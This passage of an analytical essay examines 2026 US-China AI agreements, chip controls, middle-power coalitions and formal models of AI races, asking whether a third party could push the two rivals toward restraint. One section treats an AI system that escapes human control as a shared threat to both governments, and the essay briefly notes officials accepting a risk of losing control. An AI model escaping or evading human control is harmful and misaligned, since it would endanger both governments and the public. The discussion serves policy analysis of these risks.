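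The two governments had probably agreed on the channel in principle and left its rules for later. On 3 October, a week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described such a system as a future US proposal.

China's ministry also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military scare, but the ministry's text does not connect it with AI. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The article quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

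### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two had talked about super intelligence and thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails". He added, "we didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulations meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow them.

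This was barely an agreement. Trump said they shared the view that some guardrails would be good, but he didn't name any. Still, his position had shifted a little since September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. The conversation may also have been the "next exchange" that the two governments had promised for November, since the Korean news agency Yonhap had expected that to mean the leaders' meeting.

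Bessent described something more definite the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he counted an understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip. But he described it in three ways in one interview:

- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
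- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These are very different commitments. The first would cover a single drone choosing a target. Under the last, a general could order an attack and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets, because a human had been involved in launching the operation. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it could describe an officer who studies the evidence for each strike or one who approves a long list of targets in a few minutes.

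Both accounts of the Shenzhen meeting come from the American side. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business.

### What the commitments require

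| Commitment | What it requires | Does it limit AI development? | Could the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state actors (May) | Nothing yet; the governments announced an intention | No, though it might restrict who can use a model | There is no text to check against |
| AI Dialogue (September) | Meeting and exchanging views | No | Yes, since each side knows whether the other attended |
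| Incident channel (September) | Setting up a line of communication | No | Its existence, yes; whether a government reported every incident, no |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Nothing specific | No | No |
| Human involvement in major military operations (November) | Keeping a person in some decisions | No; it concerns use | Hardly, without access to military software and records |

The incident channel is the most useful of these. Governments that distrust each other can still benefit from it, because a country under attack from an AI system needs to know quickly whether the other government ordered the attack. The channel also needs little verification, since a government would use it mainly when it wanted the other to believe something. Its weakness is that a government can keep quiet about an accident that embarrasses it.

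The military understanding would matter more if both armed forces followed it, but it is much harder to check. A drone looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose its target, and a software update could remove the person from that decision within minutes. Each government would have to trust the other's word or accept inspections that neither has offered.

### The chip restrictions

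Washington took one step in 2026 that could slow AI development, but it was aimed only at China. On 16 November, three days before Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware.

This differs from bilateral restraint because the United States accepted no limit on its own companies' computing power in return. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. That is possible, since rivals can race to build a technology and still agree not to use it in certain ways, but the measures with the most practical effect in 2026 furthered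 the competition.

The restrictions may also matter less than they appear. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. Chinese customs blocked the chips, and in July an American trade official said that very few had arrived, according to Stan. In November Bessent was still complaining of a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. He thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

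It seems odd that Beijing refused chips it could buy while, as Roytburg reports, Xi was asking Trump to loosen the controls. Perhaps the Chinese government hoped to get something better and did not want its companies to depend on chips that Bessent's side treated as Nvidia's second tier. Whatever the reason, a buyer that turns down legal chips is less vulnerable to a threat to withhold them.

There is little sign that Washington timed the restrictions to influence the summit. They followed spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, which had already set off an argument within the administration about chip policy. The restrictions did not visibly damage the meeting either. Xi told Trump that relations were "generally stable" and improving.

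### The reasons officials gave

The clearest case of an official citing a third party came in May, when Bessent said the talks would look for ways to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Criminals and terrorists are a good subject for two governments that distrust each other, because neither has to accuse the other of anything. But the protocol did not follow, so fear of these groups can't be said to have brought about an agreement.

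It did not follow, and the September texts do not mention non-state actors. Bessent spoke that month of "common goals and common threats", which could include criminals, but he mostly argued for more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He did not say whose misuse he meant, and the phrase could apply equally to hackers and governments.

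The evidence for other states is weaker still. Trump and Xi discussed North Korea, Russia and Iran in September, but the published results on Iran concern nuclear weapons and shipping. After Shenzhen, Trump spoke hopefully of a three-way meeting with Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, but BigGo Finance's report of this does not connect it with AI. No official cited AI developers in other countries as a reason for the United States and China to restrain themselves. The foreign developers who worried Bessent were Chinese, and he concluded that the United States should stay ahead.

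Fear of accidents and misunderstandings explains the incident channel at least as well, without requiring a third party. Some American AI companies wanted something similar. On 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for a global alert system, along with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and a way for governments to verify each other's promises. He spoke three days after Bessent made his proposal, so the speech cannot have prompted it, though the companies may have pressed the idea earlier in private.

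Trade bargaining probably made the talks easier to arrange. Bessent and He were already negotiating over tariffs, and the September summit also covered $30 billion of goods on each side and American coal, so both leaders could easily add an AI dialogue to the list. Xi met Trump three days after Washington tightened its chip controls in November, which suggests that getting better chips was not China's main reason for agreeing to talk about AI. However, China may have gone ahead with the meeting to preserve the wider trade truce.

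Public concern is harder to assess. Trump had been resisting calls to slow down AI, arguing that this would help China catch up. His softer language in November may have been a response to those calls, but he did not give that as his reason, and neither did Bessent, Xi or Wang when they explained the agreements.

Bessent had another explanation for China's interest. He told CNBC in May that Beijing would discuss guardrails only because the United States was ahead. This explanation suited him, because it made the American lead an argument for arms control as well as for winning. Wang's description of a fair relationship, in which neither country seeks "unilateral absolute advantage", suggests that Beijing did worry about falling behind. But if China is trying to catch up, it may welcome talks about AI and still refuse any limit on building it, as Moscow refused a missile freeze in 1964.

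## Who could be the third party in an AI rivalry

China could put pressure on Moscow in 1971 because Soviet leaders feared that China would side with Washington. The same fear could push the United States and China towards limits on AI only if one of them worried that a third party might join the other.

A danger to both Washington and Beijing, such as terrorists with powerful AI, can give them a shared interest in cooperating. But it cannot make either government feel isolated, because neither expects the terrorists to take the other's side.

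### Four questions for each candidate

1. Does it threaten at least one of the leading powers?
2. Would a limit agreed between the two leaders reduce the threat?
3. Could it exploit their restraint, for example by catching up while they hold back?
4. Could it align with one leader against the other?

In 1971 China threatened the Soviet Union along their border and could align with Washington. An arms agreement did nothing about Chinese troops, but it improved Moscow's relationship with Washington and so made a Chinese-American alignment less dangerous for the Soviet Union. China was also too far behind to overtake either superpower during a five-year freeze.

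| Candidate | Threatens a leader? | Would a limit reduce the threat? | Could it exploit restraint? | Could it align? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China in 1971 | Yes, the Soviet Union | Indirectly | Hardly | Yes |
| Russia | Yes, the United States | Hardly | Little sign of it | Yes, and it is already close to China |
| Middle powers | Yes, by withholding supplies | No | Slowly | Yes, though many have already chosen |
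| Criminals and terrorists | Both | Yes, if it kept strong models from them | Only with models they steal, rent or download | No |
| Independent developers of open-weight models | Both, indirectly | Only if it covered them too | Yes | Yes, but with little weight |
| AI that escapes control | Both | Yes, if it came early enough | Possibly, once such a system existed | Not as a state can |

### Drawing Russia away from China

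Some American strategists want Washington to repeat Nixon's manoeuvre, this time befriending Russia and leaving China out. Commentators call this a "reverse Kissinger".

Supporters see China as the greater threat and Russia as a possible counterweight, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Can Kissinger's Cold War Diplomacy Guide Today's Russia–China Challenge?* They worry about the two countries' combined territory, wealth and nuclear weapons. Prospect's *The flaw in Trump's genius China strategy* describes the hope of leaving Beijing isolated and weakened. Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, has made a milder case, that the United States should have a relationship with Russia so that Moscow does not depend completely on China.

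McFaul and Medeiros, in *China and Russia Will Not Be Split*, reject the plan to divide the two countries because Nixon used a split that already existed, and Russia and China have not quarrelled today. Their trade reached a record $240 billion in 2023. Russia sells China energy that it used to sell to Europe, and Chinese companies supply parts for Russian weapons. The United States exports more fuel than it imports, so it could not replace China as a customer. Putin can also expect Trump to leave office within a few years, while Xi might rule for another decade.

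McFaul and Medeiros support the other side's case on one point, because they describe heavy reliance on China as one of Putin's main problems, and a ruler in that position might well want a second partner. But they expect him to use Washington to get better terms from Beijing without breaking with it. Washington's concessions would then help make Russia the pivot, the position the United States held in 1972.

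Oleksandr Danylyuk argues in RUSI's *Criticism of the 'Reverse Kissinger'* that courting Russia has already driven China closer to it. He points to a record number of top-level meetings in 2025 and to Xi's visit to Moscow that year, which Beijing had long hesitated over. The timing fits, but Washington was also increasing its pressure on China, which could have had the same effect. Danylyuk also blames Kissinger's original policy for reviving the Sino-Soviet partnership in the 1980s. Even if he is right, that revival came a decade after SALT I and has no bearing on whether the opening to China hurried the Moscow summit.

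A post on the Kennan Institute's blog argues that Moscow and Beijing learned from the split, and that neither wants to face the West alone again while also fighting the other. Brookings' *America's lost advantage in the strategic triangle* (2026) finds that their partnership limits what Washington can gain from their differences. A commentary in China Daily, a state newspaper, calls the American hope of exploiting those differences wishful thinking, though the paper would probably publish that view whether or not Beijing was worried.

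If Washington made some progress with Moscow, Beijing could respond by making Russia a better offer, which would be easier than accepting limits on AI. McFaul and Medeiros suggest that Beijing could finally agree to a long-delayed gas project or give more help to Russia's arms industry. Soviet leaders had no similar way to win over China in 1971 if, as one account has it, Beijing had just rejected Brezhnev's nonaggression pact.

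The proposal has very little to do with AI and is mostly about energy, Ukraine and the European allies. Its supporters want a weaker China, but they do not claim that a weaker China would agree to restrain its AI companies. Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three issued a declaration about nuclear risks, United Nations reform and fuel supplies, among other things. Reuters mentions AI only as something Trump and Xi discussed. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), Gideon Rachman thought the three had agreed on nothing significant.

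Danylyuk's own, more relevant alternative is for Washington and Beijing to control sensitive technology together and keep it from Russia, Iran and North Korea. They would then treat Russia as a shared danger instead of competing for its support. But China would have to limit Russia's access even though Russia is its closest major partner, and it has little apparent reason to do so while it regards the United States as the bigger threat.

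### Middle powers

American AI companies depend on chipmaking machines, memory chips and materials from Japan, South Korea and European Union members, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out. These countries cannot match either leader in AI, but they could withhold those supplies.

They can also take sides. By September 2026 Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. Kazakhstan joined both. The rivalry gives such "swing countries" some power, according to the Associated Press' *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), which also describes Kazakhstan's position as very precarious. Experts in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs,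 countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think countries may be running out of time to choose freely. The State Department has drafted a letter telling governments they cannot combine Pax Silica with rival initiatives, though it is unclear whether it sent the letter.

The middle powers with the most to offer, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU, have largely sided with Washington already. Beijing therefore has little chance left to prevent these alignments, much like Moscow at the end of 1978. Washington could still lose them, and in June 2026 it gave them a reason to leave when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its strongest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. But leaving would be difficult for countries that rely on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project to build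 AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

Most advice to these countries is about keeping access to AI, and some of it would speed up the race. An essay in Forethought's newsletter recommends that they exploit America's need for help in beating China. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) advises them to find chokepoints, parts of the supply chain where buyers have few alternatives. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns against threatening to withhold supplies because that would invite a confrontation with Washington.

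*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* is an exception, and it comes closer to the events of 1971 than any other proposal. Its aim is to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, and it does not assume that either superpower will cooperate at first. The plan has several steps:

- Middle powers sign an agreement that takes effect once members have at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population.
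- Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse to import their AI services.
- They respond to dangerous research with penalties that grow from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation, and claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.
- As the coalition grows, staying out becomes more expensive. Either superpower could then badly weaken the other by joining first, so each has a reason not to be last.

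The final step relies on fear of isolation, as triangular diplomacy did. But Nixon could go to Beijing without giving up any missiles, while the first superpower to join this coalition would have to stop its most ambitious AI research while its rival was still deciding.

The population threshold is also harder to reach than it looks, because the EU, Japan and South Korea together have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would need India or many poorer countries. Some poorer countries already suspect that safety rules are meant to keep technology from them. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial".

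By the proposal's own account, sanctions may fail if the superpowers believe superintelligence is close. Each middle power would also be tempted by what the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager", which is to ally with one superpower and hope that it respects its allies after it wins. To Japan or South Korea, that probably looks safer than sanctioning the country that defends them.

Middle powers are therefore the only candidates that could both align with one of the leaders in the AI race and affect the race. But neither leader would fear them unless their choices became less predictable.

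### Dangers the two governments share

Criminals and terrorists cannot train the strongest models themselves, so they depend on models that others sell, publish or fail to protect. A US-China agreement to secure these models would help both countries. A limit on the models' capabilities would help less, because existing ones can already do damage. The two governments would have to agree on who the "bad actors" were before they could agree to act against them. The Soviet proposal on provocative attacks raised the same concern in Washington.

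Open-weight models are harder to control because a developer cannot recall one after publishing it, but few of the important ones come from outside the two leading countries. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity in July on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. American developers had 33 per cent, which leaves about 1 per cent for everyone else. These figures cover one platform in one month, but they suggest that open-weight models are currently mostly a tool of the rivals, above all China, whose government could restrict its own companies.

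That could change under a freeze. If American and Chinese companies stopped improving their models, a developer in France or South Korea could keep improving the latest published version. It could also sell its work to one of the two governments, but no independent developer is yet large enough for such a sale to frighten the other. Restricting open models would also have drawbacks. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open model to defend itself against OpenAI's models because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked its staff.

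An AI system that escaped control would be the third party most dangerous to both governments. *The Coalition*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, argues that the United States and China should unite against an AI that could destroy them both. A limit would be most useful before anyone built such a system. Afterwards, the system would not obey the limit, and the two governments might want all the computing power they could get to fight it. One government might also believe it could use the system against the other, but that would be a gamble on how the system behaved rather than an alliance.

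Fear of this outcome may not be enough to restrain rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. Pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development, and their unsafe choices depended more on the state of the race than on the size of the risk. Governments have advisers and more time to think than people in an experiment, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a frightening enough danger will make rivals cooperate.

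### How more competitors can make restraint harder

A third party may also make an agreement less likely just by competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical version of this argument, long before the United States and China discussed AI risks with each other.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

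Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is the added risk of disaster, which matters to the team only if it wins, with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

This holds as long as μ is less than en. Above that, every team chooses full safety. A new competitor makes every team less careful because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2 and three each choose s = 1/3, so adding the third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. If enmity (e) among the three fell to 0.5, the chance would fall to 33 per cent.

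The exception is when each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then have less reason to take risks, and a larger field makes a strong winner more likely. At e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At μ = 1, where cutting safety matters more to winning, adding those three teams raises the chance from 56 to 72 per cent.

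Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. If a third country joined one leader's programme, their model would have two competitors instead of three, and the race might become safer. But the leader left out would probably become more hostile, and higher enmity tends to make the race more dangerous. The model does not include treaties, so it cannot show whether that leader would respond by asking for a limit.

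Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a similar result for AI companies within one country. A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces total risk by more than a certain hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting paid later. κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. Each new company raises the hurdle because each existing company then bears a smaller share of the risk it creates and has one more rival to take business from.

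| Competitors | Chance of disaster, 2013 model (μ = 1, e = 1) | Hurdle for another month's delay, 2026 model | Chance of catastrophe, 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.0% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 8.3% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 10.6% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 12.5% | 81% |

The close match between the two sets of probabilities is a coincidence. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it. The numbers illustrate how the result depends on competition and are not forecasts. If each company added its own fixed risk, a new entrant could lead the others to do less research, although total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated.

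The paper also gives a formula for how the other companies respond when one slows down slightly on its own. With N companies, the others slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company would be worth without it, and they speed up if it is less. The threshold is zero for two companies, so the rival always slows down a little. It rises to three times for three companies and eight times for four, because the remaining companies still have to beat each other.

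A common rule works much better in the model. If it bound all three companies, they would spend 69 months on development that takes 18 months when they race, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. The companies have not agreed to anything like this. In September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but it does not limit the pace of development.

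Open publication could also remove the reason to race. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. This is the best theoretical argument that independent open developers could help restrain the race. But it depends on everyone publishing everything immediately, and real companies publish late and keep their best work private. Publishing a finished model's weights also reveals much less than publishing the research behind it.

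These models describe companies or teams. Countries differ in at least one important way, which is that they can form alliances. That is how China influenced Moscow in 1971. But if a third competitor does not intend to join either leader, its main effect is to give both a reason to keep competing.

### Catching up during a freeze

The superpowers could ignore this problem in 1972 and did not need China's signature on the Interim Agreement, because China still had no missile that could reach the continental United States. Even if it had started with 20 such missiles and added 20 a year, it would have had 120 by the end of the five-year agreement, or 7 per cent of the number of American launchers.

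An AI freeze could run out of time much sooner. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, describes two rival countries, with the follower starting six months behind the leader. Learning from the leader at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and its own research provides the rest. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

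If both stop, the danger is that one will secretly start again. The paper assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheat could advance. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader's frozen position. The leader would have less time to detect the cheating and respond, and would have to pay for more monitoring. In the paper's example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year US-China pause, from 2035 to 2040.

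These figures rest on assumed values, and the follower in the example is a major AI power. No middle power could move nearly as fast today. South Korea produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The EU is seeking about €30 billion in public and private money for large AI computing centres, while five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

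Still, more countries could try to catch up than in 1972, and they would start from models and methods that the leaders had already published. They might refuse to join a limit until they had caught up. China rejects three-way nuclear cuts with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. South Korea or France could make the same argument against joining an American-Chinese limit on AI.

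### Checking compliance

Verifying an AI agreement would require much more access than counting missile silos by satellite did. In the pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited centres. Inspectors might learn things that a data centre's owner had good reason to hide. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because this kind of openness can endanger a country. Gan's own estimates do not include that danger.

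Counting chips would also resemble the weakest part of SALT I, which limited launchers but not the warheads on each missile. Under a limit on chips, developers could use better methods to get more from each one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about deterrence by sabotage, in which each country threatens to disable the other's most advanced projects. Because hardware and algorithms keep improving, such threats could slow progress but probably not stop it for good. A government might also be wrong about which data centre its rival was using.

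Better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable anyone is, because a team that finds a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. Washington and Beijing would need information about each other to verify compliance with a limit, but that information could make the race worse if the limit collapsed.

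Only a few companies make advanced chips, which gives governments some help. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the industry concentrated, tracking AI hardware, and having the United States and China tell each other where their main data centres are. But the suppliers are mostly in middle powers or the United States. China would have to trust a system that US allies could use against it, and it is already trying to make its own chips.

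The authority to control outsiders would also be new. Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union had to monitor only each other. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition and verify that nobody anywhere was advancing towards superintelligence.
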